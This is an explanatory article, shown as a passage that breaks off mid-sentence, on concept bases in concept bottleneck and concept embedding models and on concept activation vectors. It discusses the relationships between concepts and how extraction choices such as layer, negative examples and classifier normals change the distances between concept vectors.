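# Concept bases in concept-based neural networks, and why relationships between concepts matter

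## What a concept basis is

A concept-based neural network makes predictions from concepts, which are human-named properties of its input. Given a photograph of a bird, a concept-based classifier first computes a score for each concept, such as "grey wing" or "yellow head", and then computes the species from those scores. An ordinary image classifier computes the species from the pixels, using internal numbers that mean little to a reader.

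Such a network also represents each concept with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The set of these vectors is the model's concept basis. The arrangement of the vectors is evidence about which concepts the model treats as alike. If the vector for "yellow head" is close to the one for "yellow neck" and far from the one for "green tail", the model probably treats "yellow head" as more like "yellow neck" than "green tail".

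Much of the work on this subject uses Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes marked for each photograph. The marks are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, and workers disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) cleaned up the marks by majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow was. They then dropped every concept that fewer than ten species had, which left 112 concepts in 28 groups of mutually exclusive options, such as a back pattern that is solid, striped or multi-coloured.

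Because of the vote, every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels. The data therefore contain at most 200 distinct concept patterns, and any regularity between two concepts in CUB reflects differences across species, not individual birds.

### The concept bottleneck model

Each CUB photograph is annotated with a species and a row of 112 ones and zeros, one per concept. For a photograph of a crow, "black wing" is 1 and "grey wing" is 0. The concept bottleneck model (CBM) of Koh and colleagues predicts the species in two stages. The first stage, g, maps the image x to k numbers, one per concept, so k = 112 here. The second stage, the label predictor f, maps those k numbers to a species. The full prediction is f(g(x)). The middle layer is a bottleneck because f has no other access to the photograph.

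Building one only requires resizing one layer of an ordinary image network to exactly k units and adding a training penalty whenever a unit disagrees with the annotation for its concept. The part of g that outputs the score for one concept is that concept's detector. On CUB the label predictor is a single linear layer, so the score for "crow" is a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores, and anyone can look up the weight on "black wing".

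Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- Independent training fits f on the true annotations and g on the images, and joins them only at test time.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on whatever g outputs, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum of the species error and the concept error. The label predictor's needs can therefore reshape the concept scores.

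On CUB, the jointly trained model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network with the same layers and no concept penalty. The other two versions were wrong about 24% of the time. The detectors were wrong on only about 3% of concept marks, but this makes them look slightly better than they are. "Absent" marks outnumber "present" marks about nine to one on average, so a detector that always output "absent" would be wrong on only about 10%.

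The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model while it is in use, which is called intervention. Suppose glare on the crow's feathers leads the detector for "black wing" to output 0.2. Someone who can see that the wing is black changes the value to 1. Only the label predictor then runs again, using the corrected list.

On CUB, the label predictor in the sequential and joint versions takes raw scores rather than probabilities, so there is no natural value, such as 1, for marking a concept as present. Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected all the concepts in a group together, reasoning that a person who names the wing colour has answered every wing-colour question.

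These experiments used the annotations in place of a person's corrections. CUB accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected, because the experiment picked the groups at random. A second task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Both results are somewhat optimistic. On CUB, the simulated expert never made a mistake, and every bird of a species was assigned the same concepts.

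An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model, which doesn't imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate. Correcting one concept also leaves the others unchanged. If a person corrects "grey wing", the score for "grey tail" doesn't change, even if birds with grey wings usually have grey tails.

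The two-stage idea predates 2020. *Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that systems from 2009 recognised faces and animals by their attributes, and that end-to-end networks later overtook them in accuracy. Models since 2020 have kept the bottleneck. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports in its survey of the field that many now avoid the need for concept annotations on each picture by using networks trained on pairs of images and text, chiefly CLIP.

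### The concept embedding model

One number per concept can carry too little information. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a toy task that has two yes-or-no concepts. The label is 1 when exactly one of them is true. A linear label predictor cannot compute that rule from two numbers, and the bottleneck models that had only two numbers scored about 51%, little better than chance. The concept embedding model (CEM) scored about 99% with the same kind of label predictor.

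It does so by giving each concept a vector in place of a single score. For the crow photograph the steps are these:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of hidden numbers, h.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn h into two vectors of m numbers. One, c⁺, is the "present" version of the concept and the other, c⁻, is the "absent" version. On CUB, m was 16.
3. A scoring layer reads the two vectors side by side and outputs p, the probability that the concept is present: p = σ(W·[c⁺, c⁻] + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. All concepts share the same W and b, so on CUB 32 weights and one constant have to serve for all 112.
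4. The model mixes the two versions in proportion to that probability: c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
5. The 112 mixed vectors, joined end to end, make a bottleneck of 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers, and a linear label predictor computes the species from them.

Training minimises the average over the training examples of

L = L_task(y, f(g(x))) + α · L_concept(c, p),

where y is the true species, c in this formula is the row of true concept marks and p the row of predicted probabilities. Both terms are cross-entropies, which penalise a model for giving low probability to the right answer. The constant α sets how much the concepts matter relative to the species, and on CUB it was 5. Neither term refers to the position of one concept's vector relative to another's.

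A small case with invented numbers shows the mixture at work. Let m = 2, and let the model produce c⁺ = (2.0, 0.5) and c⁻ = (0.4, 1.5) for "black wing". Because of the glare, the scoring layer returns p = 0.1. The mixed vector is then

0.1 · (2.0, 0.5) + 0.9 · (0.4, 1.5) = (0.56, 1.40).

Suppose the label predictor's weights for "crow" on these two numbers are 1 and −0.5. "Black wing" then contributes 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14 to the crow score, slightly lowering the score of the correct label. If a person intervenes and sets p to 1, the mixture becomes c⁺, which is (2.0, 0.5), and the contribution rises to 2.0 − 0.25 = 1.75.

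To get the model used to such switches, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made them at random during training. Each concept's predicted p had a 0.25 probability of being replaced by the true label. Models trained this way responded markedly better to later interventions.

On CUB, the CEM identified the right species 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a jointly trained CBM with one probability per concept and 73.4% for a network without concept supervision. The drawback is that the extra room in a concept's vector can hold information about something else, as the toy task shows. A linear label predictor only adds up the contributions of the concept vectors. If each vector depended only on its own concept, no such sum could give the "exactly one" rule. In a CEM that solves the task, one concept's vector must therefore contain information about the other concept, or something equivalent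 to it. Likewise, the vector for "black wing" can hold much more than whether the wing is black.

### Concept vectors and the formal definition

Concept vectors can be found in networks that were not designed around concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, fed a trained network photographs with and without a concept, such as stripes, and recorded the activations in one layer. They then fitted a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

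CAVs and CEM vectors come from very different procedures, but each supplies a list of numbers for a concept, and that is all the general definition requires. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, introduced it. For a model with k concepts, the concept basis is the set

B = {v(1), ..., v(k)}, with each v(j) in R^d,

where v(j) is the vector for concept j and R^d is the space of all lists of d real numbers. For a CEM with the CUB settings above, k is 112 and d is 16. Since a CEM computes a fresh vector for each photograph, the v(j) in its basis is an average over the training photographs that have the concept. For CAVs, d is the number of activations in the layer the analyst chose.

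The term predates Raman and colleagues' definition. The survey *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) uses "interpretable concept basis" for an earlier method that, much like the CAV, fits a linear classifier for each concept, using the second-to-last layer of a network. The method then tries to write the weights for each class as a combination of concept vectors, so "basis" is close to its textbook meaning. Raman and colleagues added a definition that covers any concept-based model, and treated the whole set of concept vectors as an object to measure and compare.

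In linear algebra, the vectors of a basis are independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, and they span the space, meaning that every point in it is a linear combination of them. A concept basis need not meet either condition. Raman and colleagues say that their vectors are "not necessarily independent", and with the CEM above they cannot be, because the basis has 112 vectors and a 16-dimensional space has room for at most 16 independent ones. CAVs can fail to span the space. In a layer with 2,000 activations, 112 CAVs span at most 112 dimensions, and the network may well use the rest for things nobody has named.

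*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) is stricter and requires concept vectors to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). It gives the example of "car" and "red", which are independent concepts. It argues that if the angle between their vectors were less than 90 degrees, some image patches that count as "car" would inevitably count as "red" too, just because of the geometry.

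That argument works well for unrelated concepts, but many concepts are related. Kim and colleagues noted that the CAVs for brown hair and black hair are often "far from orthogonal", and they regarded this as natural and even useful. Strict orthogonality would also make distances useless for studying relationships between concepts. If all the vectors are at right angles and have the same length, every concept is equally far from every other, so "yellow head" is no nearer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". The loose sense of "basis" allows these distances to differ.

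### Detecting concepts and arranging them

It would be easy to assume that a model which detects every concept well must also have the relationships right. It need not. Suppose, in a simplified model with invented numbers, that each concept has a vector of two numbers and that the detector looks only at the first. Two models, A and B, end up with these bases:

| Concept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
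| Grey wing | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) |
| Grey tail | (1, 0.8) | (1, −0.8) |
| Yellow head | (1, −0.7) | (1, 0.7) |

The first numbers are the same in both models, so the detectors perform identically. The species predictions can also be the same. Model B differs from model A only in the sign of the second number for two concepts, and a linear label predictor has separate weights for each concept's numbers, so it can cancel the difference by flipping the sign of two weights. No test of accuracy on concepts or species would then distinguish the models, even though the distances between their concepts differ. In model A the nearest neighbour of "grey wing" is "grey tail", at a distance of 0.1, while in model B it is "yellow head", at 0.2, and "grey tail" is 1.7 away.

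Trained models similarly show that two representations can be about equally good for detecting the same concepts but differ considerably in what other information they hold. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs on CUB with only 28 of the 112 concepts, alongside a rival design that has one number per concept plus a shared pool of unlabelled units. The two detected those 28 concepts about equally well, with 95.5% accuracy for the CEM and 95.3% for the rival. Simple linear classifiers trained to predict the other 84 concepts from each bottleneck reached 94.3% for the CEM and 91.8% for the rival. If these 84 concepts are about as rare as CUB concepts in general, answering "absent" every time would score around 90%, so the CEM's classifiers would beat that baseline by about 4 points and the rival's by about 2.

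That experiment compares what the bottlenecks of two designs contain, but it does not measure how the vectors in a bottleneck lie relative to one another. Raman and colleagues examined this directly in CEMs that differed only in their random seed. On CUB, hardly any of a concept's nearest neighbours in one run were its nearest neighbours in the next. By contrast, concept accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across the five CEMs in the 28-concept experiment. These results come from separate experiments with different training set-ups, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they are what one would expect from a loss that scores each concept against its own annotation and does not constrain the distances between concepts.

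## Which relationships are wanted, and why

If a concept's nearest neighbours change between training runs, that is a fault only if the neighbours were meant to reflect some relationship between the concepts. Researchers use "inter-concept relationship" for several kinds of connection, and distances that capture one kind can miss or contradict another.

### Six kinds of relationship

| Relationship | Example | What the geometry would need |
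|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Birds with grey wings usually have grey tails | Vectors that lie closer together the more examples the concepts share |
| Similarity of meaning | "Black body" and "grey body" are both dark body colours | A short distance, whether or not the concepts ever appear together |
| Mutual exclusion | A bird with a black body doesn't have a white one | A separation larger than the usual gap between unrelated concepts |
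| "Is a kind of" | Onions are vegetables | One region inside another, or an arrow between the concepts |
| Causation | A lung disease leads doctors to use a support device | An arrow, plus a rule for what changes when someone alters the cause |
| Similar effect on the label | "White body" and "white head" both make "pigeon" more likely | A list for each concept with one number per label, and similar lists close together |

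The pigeon example comes from Raman and colleagues, who score a concept's effect by comparing a model's predictions on images with and without the concept. They also note that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices, which is only a co-occurrence. The distance between those two concepts would be just as short whether the illness led to the device, the device led to the illness, or some hospital habit produced both.

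Two concepts can be similar in meaning but mutually exclusive, as "black body" and "grey body" are if a bird can have only one body colour. Their vectors would then need to be close together to reflect the similarity in meaning, but far apart to reflect the exclusion.

When concepts are rare, the distance between their vectors also barely distinguishes mutual exclusion from no relationship. Raman and colleagues build a reference basis, the label basis, from the annotations alone. Each concept's vector has one entry per training example: 1 if the example has the concept and 0 if not. Suppose that each of two concepts appears in 100 of 1,000 photographs, a frequency typical of CUB. If the concepts are unrelated, about 10 photographs should show both, and their label vectors are then √180 ≈ 13.4 apart. If they exclude each other, no photograph shows both, and the distance is √200 ≈ 14.1.

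### A distance has no direction

"Is a kind of" runs one way. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, give the example of "contains onions", which can hold only where "contains vegetables" does. Suppose 40 images show vegetables and 10 of these show onions. Then

P(vegetables | onions) = 10/10 = 1, but P(onions | vegetables) = 10/40 = 0.25.

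The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot equal both of these probabilities. In the label basis, the vectors for onions and vegetables are √30 ≈ 5.5 apart because they differ on 30 images. Two concepts that appear in 40 images each and share 25 are also √30 apart, but an image containing either one has a 0.625 probability of containing the other. The angle between the vectors has the same limitation. The cosine is 0.5 for onions and vegetables, and also for two concepts that appear in 20 images each and share 10.

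The label vectors contain the one-way information, but a distance alone cannot recover it. Dividing the number of images with both onions and vegetables by the number with onions gives 1, while dividing it by the number with vegetables gives 0.25. Raman and colleagues use this ratio to estimate a full table of one-way probabilities, M(i, j) = P(concept j | concept i), and argue that the estimate approaches the true table as the number of examples grows. The method relies on the number of images that have each concept, which label vectors record but the lengths of CEM vectors and CAVs do not.

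The nearest-neighbour relation can be asymmetric. For example, "vegetables" may be the nearest neighbour of "onions" while the nearest neighbour of "vegetables" is a different concept. This asymmetry depends on how crowded the space around each vector is, and it need not match any implication between the concepts.

Some models therefore represent relationships with something other than distances. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a family of CBMs that represent the correlations between concepts with a multivariate normal distribution, but correlations are symmetric, as distances are. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead uses a graph whose edges can have a direction, so an edge from "onions" to "vegetables" does not imply the reverse.

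### A concept's content and its place among other concepts

*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) draws a more general contrast between mathematical languages such as vectors and probability distributions, which define a concept by its own content, and languages such as graphs and logic, which define it by its connections to other concepts. A further group, which includes dynamical systems, describes how concepts form and change. The paper rates ten such languages on thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts. Geometry supports judgements of similarity naturally but needs extra machinery for inference, such as concluding that an animal is a herbivore because it is a zebra. Logic supports inference naturally but needs extra machinery for similarity.

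A concept basis has features of both kinds. Each vector is content in Shani's sense, since it is a list of numbers that could exist without the others. Raman and colleagues, however, interpret only the distances between vectors, which depend on where each concept lies relative to the others. Rotating the whole basis would change the vectors but not these distances. On Shani's ratings, such a basis should be good for graded similarity and poor for implications, which fits the onion example.

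These ratings are one author's judgements, and the experiment that tests them gives modest support. Shani used nine of the languages to sort the same items into categories and compared the results with people's categories. Among the six methods that had no access to category labels, the two that Shani had rated as natural for the task were the most accurate, geometry at 0.607 and graphs at 0.552. But dynamical systems, which didn't have that rating, scored 0.541, so most of the support comes from geometry.

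One item in the experiment, "crowbar", shows that two vectors can be close because of how they were computed, even when the concepts have little in common. People classed it as a carpenter's tool, but all four methods that relied on word embeddings put it among birds, because its vector averages over pieces of the word, and one piece is "crow". Its cosine with "crow" was 0.735, and with other tools it never exceeded 0.32. The agreement of the four methods was weak evidence, since they all started from the same vectors.

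### Four places where a relationship can hold

It matters where a relationship is supposed to hold. There are four possibilities:

- In the world, birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails.
- In the annotations, the marks for the two concepts tend to coincide.
- In the model's representation, the two concept vectors lie close together.
- In the model's predictions, the connection makes a difference, so that removing it would change some of the labels.

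Any of these can hold without the next. For example, Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and in the version that Raman and colleagues use, each digit comes in only one colour. "Digit 2" and "colour 2" therefore always occur together, but only in this dataset, since nothing about the number 2 requires a particular colour.

Real datasets can also differ from the knowledge they are supposed to encode. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) asked four specialists in medical coding to examine MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records with diagnosis codes. The specialists found that its classification of diseases didn't always match the World Health Organization's. Such discrepancies can arise because coders are inexperienced, the rules are complicated or someone wants a larger insurance payment. A model that fits these annotations perfectly would learn the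 discrepancies too.

The unstable CEMs on CUB show a gap between annotations and representation, since their neighbours differed although every run had the same annotations.

The gap between representation and prediction is harder to measure. Distances alone cannot show what a model uses, as the simplified models A and B illustrate. Raman and colleagues' score for a concept's effect on the label does involve predictions, but it compares different images and never changes the concept. If exactly the same photographs show grey wings and grey tails, the two concepts get identical scores for every species, even if the label predictor gives "grey tail" a weight of zero.

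Intervention is a more direct test because it changes the concept's value. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that on CUB, replacing predicted concepts with the true ones raised accuracy less for a CEM than for a CBM. The paper treats a strong response to intervention as consistent with predictions that go through the concepts, but not as a direct causal measurement of how much information bypasses them.

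Even a strong response shows only that the model uses the concepts, not that it uses a relationship between them. A linear label predictor only adds up contributions, so it can treat "grey wing" and "grey tail" alike, but it cannot make the effect of one depend on the other. A model with such a predictor can use that kind of relationship only earlier, when it computes the concepts from the image.

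### How well the reasons hold up

**Checking the model.** Raman and colleagues describe comparing concept vectors as a sanity check on whether a model has captured known patterns. Boggust and colleagues similarly argue that interpretability methods which test each concept in isolation do not show how the model organises its concepts, and that this organisation affects how it performs on new data.

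Their own method derives relationships from a model's output probabilities instead of its vectors. They applied it to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, sorted into 20 groups such as trees and people. A decision fits these groups if the classifier is confident of one class, or at least of one group. Splitting probability between two kinds of tree therefore fits, unlike splitting it between an elephant and a mushroom. Decisions that fit made up nearly half of the total but only 18% of the mistakes. Since the classifier was right 67.7% of the time overall, roughly one in eight of these decisions was wrong, compared with about half of the rest. Part of that difference is expected, because decisions made with confidence in a single class count as fitting, and confident answers are usually right more often.

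A failed check doesn't show what is at fault. The classifier split its probability for one image between shark, whale and dolphin. That counts against it because CIFAR-100 groups sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. But gills and blowholes are hard to see in a 32 by 32 pixel image, and Boggust and colleagues suggest that one could redraw the groups if only visual likeness matters. The check is useful for finding possible problems, but a failure shows that the model is wrong only if the known pattern is both correct and visible in the data.

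**Likeness to human reasoning.** Raman et al. and Hill et al. both argue that people reason with relationships between concepts, and both cite the psychologists McClelland and Rogers. Psychologists have disputed how people store general knowledge. In 1968 Quillian proposed a tree in which "can fly" is stored once, under "bird", and "canary" inherits it. If people stored knowledge this way, they should confirm a fact stored under "canary" faster than one stored higher in the tree, but controlled experiments found no such difference. People also confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although "bird" is nearer to "chicken" in the tree.

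McClelland and Rogers favour a neural network, designed by David Rumelhart, that contains no tree. The input is an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and the network learns to output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". It represents each of eight plants and animals as a pattern of activity across eight internal units. During training, the patterns for plants separate from those for animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one bird from another. Rumelhart then added a new item, the sparrow, and taught the network only that it is a bird, an animal and a living thing. The network then correctly output that a sparrow can fly and has feathers, because the sparrow's pattern had become similar to those of the robin and the canary.

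Human development and illness show a comparable order. In *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, Rogers and McClelland describe how infants come to treat related things as similar even when they share few visible features, learning broad categories before finer ones. People with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of meanings, tend to lose the finer distinctions first. One patient correctly named a picture of a swan in September 1991, called it a bird six months later and an animal a year after that.

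Rumelhart's network is decent support for studying distances, since it shows how similarity between representations can carry general knowledge. It is weaker support for building a hierarchy into a model. Hill and colleagues cite the work for the idea that people reason hierarchically, but the network learned its hierarchy from training rather than having it built in.

The comparison has other limits. The network receives ready-made items and properties, not pictures. Jain, Lake and Gureckis call its choice of features a well-known limitation in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, and extend the model to raw pixels. People also consider causes when they decide what something is. Older children tend to say that a raccoon in a skunk costume is still a raccoon, but many accept that an injection soon after birth could turn one into a skunk. The animal looks like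 a skunk in both cases, so appearance cannot explain the difference. Even a perfect match with human similarity judgements would not make a model's predictions more accurate.

**Correcting errors.** If someone confirms that a bird has grey wings, a known relationship could help correct the model's value for "grey tail" as well. Raman and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can work with a good basis and do harm with a poor one. Confirming onions also confirms vegetables, but marking onions as present because vegetables are confirmed and the two concepts are close would be wrong for 30 of the 40 images in the example. The model doesn't need to represent the relationship for this purpose, because a table of co-occurrences compiled from the annotations could supply it.

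**Fewer annotations.** A CEM needs separate labels for vegetables, onions and carrots if it is to report on all three. A known hierarchy reduces the labelling work, because any image labelled "onions" can automatically be labelled "vegetables". Hill and colleagues want to reduce it in the other direction. They train a CEM on coarse labels such as "contains vegetables" and then look for finer concepts among its vectors. "Vegetables" doesn't imply "onions", so this works only if the CEM has kept information about onions that wasn't in its concept labels. In other settings, researchers call such extra information leakage and treat it as a fault. A person also still has to look at example images and decide what each discovered concept means.

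### Relationships that the model does not use

The main objection is that an explanation should describe the model. If a basis shows "grey wing" and "grey tail" close together but the model's predictions don't depend on that connection, the basis will mislead anyone who uses it to understand those predictions. The label basis is an extreme case, because it captures co-occurrences in the annotations without involving a model. Training a model to place related concepts together wouldn't necessarily help, since the distances between concepts can change without affecting any prediction.

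One reply is to claim only that distances are evidence about how a model represents concepts. Finding out whether the model uses a relationship requires a further test, such as changing the concepts separately and together. Another reply is that correcting errors requires relationships that are true of birds, whether or not the model represents them. A designer who wants a relationship to affect predictions can also build it into the model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* does this by using its graph to restrict which concepts can pass information to which others.

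These replies seem right, but accepting them means giving up part of the original argument. Raman and colleagues say that relationships between concepts can help practitioners understand the reasoning behind a model's predictions, which a concept basis cannot do on its own.

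## How to extract a concept basis from a model

Distances between concept vectors depend on the extraction procedure as well as on the model. From the same activations, one procedure can give two concepts similar vectors while another gives them nearly opposite ones. Raman and colleagues compare bases from four procedures, two of which do not use a trained model.

### The four procedures

A CAV comes from a linear classifier fitted to the activations in one layer of a trained network. For "grey wing", the positive examples are images with grey wings, and the negative examples may be images without them or random images. If a is the list of activations for an image, the classifier labels the image "grey wing" when a·v + b > 0. The analyst discards b and keeps v, the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary (its normal).

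Repeating this for every concept gives a basis. All the CAVs must come from the same layer, because the numbers in another layer refer to different units. Raman and colleagues took theirs from VGG16, a standard image network, and compared each concept with three others chosen at random. The classifiers are typically 80–95% accurate, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024).

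For a CEM, the analyst needs neither negative examples nor a classifier. In symbols, the average that Raman and colleagues use is

v(j) = (1/|A_j|) · Σ c_j(i), summed over the images i in A_j,

where A_j is the set of training images annotated with concept j and c_j(i) is the CEM's vector for concept j on image i. Their main text uses the mixed vector here, but their appendix says that the "positive embeddings" represent each concept, which suggests the "present" version alone. The two are almost the same when the detector is confident and right. In the earlier example of a crow photographed in glare, though, the mixed vector was (0.56, 1.40) and the "present" version was (2.0, 0.5). If the detector often misses a concept, the choice between them could change its neighbours.

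Concept2Vec adapts word2vec, a method that gives words similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts. It treats the concepts marked present in one photograph like the words in a sentence. Raman and colleagues train a small skip-gram network to predict whether two concepts come from the same photograph or from different ones. Training makes the vectors of concepts that often occur together nearly parallel. In principle, two concepts that never occur together, such as "black body" and "grey body", could also end up with fairly close vectors because they occur with the same other concepts.

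The label basis requires no training. With the 4,796 CUB photographs that Raman and colleagues trained on, each of its vectors has 4,796 entries.

| Basis | Made from | Length of each vector | What can change it, besides the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVs | A trained model and annotated examples | Number of activations in the layer | The model's training run, the layer, the examples, the classifier's settings |
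| CEM averages | A trained CEM and annotated examples | 16 with the published CUB settings | The model's training run, mixed or "present" vectors |
| Concept2Vec | Annotations alone | Chosen by the analyst | Random starting values, training settings |
| Label basis | Annotations alone | Number of training examples | Nothing |

Concept2Vec and the label basis therefore describe a dataset, not a model. CAVs and CEM averages depend on a model, but also on the annotations, which determine which images count as having the concept. So an annotation error can affect all four.

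### The layer

Nicolson and colleagues examined whether CAVs from two layers can have the same meaning. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. They call the vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every image.

Moving the activations along the first CAV and then passing them forward must give the same result as passing them forward and then moving them along the second CAV.

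Adding v₁ to the activations almost never changes the output of f by exactly the same v₂ for every input. Suppose that f replaces negative numbers with zero, as a common operation in neural networks does, and that v₁ adds 1. Moving an activation from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but moving one from −3 to −2 leaves the output at zero, so no single v₂ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, if f is smooth, consistent vectors exist only when f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats each time the activations move by v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have that form.

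They also measured the practical effect, using the score that Kim and colleagues designed CAVs to compute. This score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along a concept's CAV raises the model's output for that class. Comparing it with the scores of random CAVs shows whether the concept appears to count for or against the class. In a test on Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, the concept "cross" appeared to count for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. Inaccurate classifiers don't explain this reversal, since they identified shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

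Such contradictions occur in a minority of cases. Nicolson and colleagues rated the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, for unanimity. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest (a rating of 0.5 or lower) in 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet.

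These results are about a class's sensitivity to a concept, but their likely cause would also affect the distances between concepts. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different layers capture different components of a concept. Networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and more abstract properties in later ones. "Grey wing" might therefore be nearest to "grey tail" in an early layer, because they share a colour, and to "black wing" in a later one, because they share a body part. Their advice to make CAVs in several layers seems right for concept bases too, because we learn little about the model as a whole from two concepts being close in only one layer.

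### The examples

The negative examples affect a CAV as much as the positive ones do, but analysts often choose them less carefully. Nicolson and colleagues show this with a network trained to recognise melanoma. Their medical concepts came from a dataset in which experts had marked features of skin lesions, such as vascular structures, as regular, irregular or absent. The classifiers for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives, compared with 60–75% with images marked "absent".

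But with the "absent" negatives, concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a cosine of zero or below with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the two concepts looked alike because they shared a negative set.

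An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. It uses the average activations of the positive examples minus those of the negatives as a simple stand-in for a CAV. The averages are (3, 1) for regular structures, (1, 3) for irregular ones, (2, 2) for random images and (0, 0) for images with no such structures.

- With random negatives, the vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is −1.
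- With "absent" negatives, the vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their cosine is 0.6.

The network and the positive examples are the same in both cases. The straight-line distance between the two vectors is also the same, 2.8, because subtracting the same average from both vectors doesn't change the distance between them. The distance can differ between the cases if the analyst rescales the vectors to equal length or uses separate negative examples for each concept.

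Nicolson and colleagues conclude from the high similarity that the CAVs don't represent the concepts they are labelled with. A milder reading is that the similarity is real, but the label "regular vascular structures" is misleading about what the vector contrasts. A vector that separates regular structures from no structures at all should reflect the presence of structures as well as their regularity, and the vector for irregular structures should also reflect their presence. Under either reading, an analyst who wants to compare concepts should use one negative set for all of them, or at least report which sets they used.

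Nicolson and colleagues credit an early paper, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), with demonstrating that the similarity between concepts varies with the method used to create their vectors. *Net2Vec* represents a concept by the weights that best combine a layer's filters, each of which responds to one kind of pattern across an image. Fong and Vedaldi learned these weights separately for two tasks. In the segmentation task, the weighted filters had to mark which pixels belong to the concept, and in the classification task they had to detect whether an image contains it anywhere.

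One plausible reason is that the two tasks use different negatives. Fong and Vedaldi trained the segmentation weights only on images that contain the concept, so the negatives for "sheep" are the other pixels in pictures of sheep. For the classification weights, the negatives are other pictures. If sheep usually stand on grass, then grass is useful evidence for classification, but segmentation has to exclude it. "Sheep" and "grass" should therefore be closer under classification.

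Positive examples can also add unintended content. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with stripes on only one side and got vectors for "stripes on the left" or "stripes on the right". In the melanoma data, their CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images raised the CAV's accuracy but only slightly reduced its bias towards the top.

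### The boundary's normal or the difference of means

Given a layer and sets of positive and negative examples, there are two natural ways to compute a concept's direction. The standard CAV uses the normal to a linear classifier's boundary, which is the better direction for telling the two sets of activations apart. The other way is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. This difference of means shows how the activations change on average when the concept is present.

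Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second sensor picks up the signal. In another of their examples, the two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

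In a concept basis, the same effect can reverse the apparent relationship between two concepts. Take a layer with two activations and two concepts, again with invented numbers. The differences of means are

d₁ = (1, 0.5) and d₂ = (0.5, 1).

Their cosine is (0.5 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.8, so the concepts look alike. Now suppose that among images with the same value of a concept, each activation has variance 1 and the two have covariance 0.9:

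Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

If the activations follow a normal distribution with this covariance, whether or not the concept is present, the normal of the optimal linear classifier is w = Σ⁻¹d. Here

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) · [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]],

which gives, up to the factor 1/0.19,

w₁ = (0.55, −0.40) and w₂ = (−0.40, 0.55).

The cosine between the normals is (−0.22 − 0.22)/0.4625 ≈ −0.95, so they point in almost opposite directions, even though the other method places the two concepts close together.

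The reason is that the two activations usually rise and fall together. The variance is 1.9 along the direction (1, 1) but only 0.1 along (1, −1). Both concepts shift the activations mostly along (1, 1), which is what they have in common, and slightly along (1, −1), where they shift in opposite directions:

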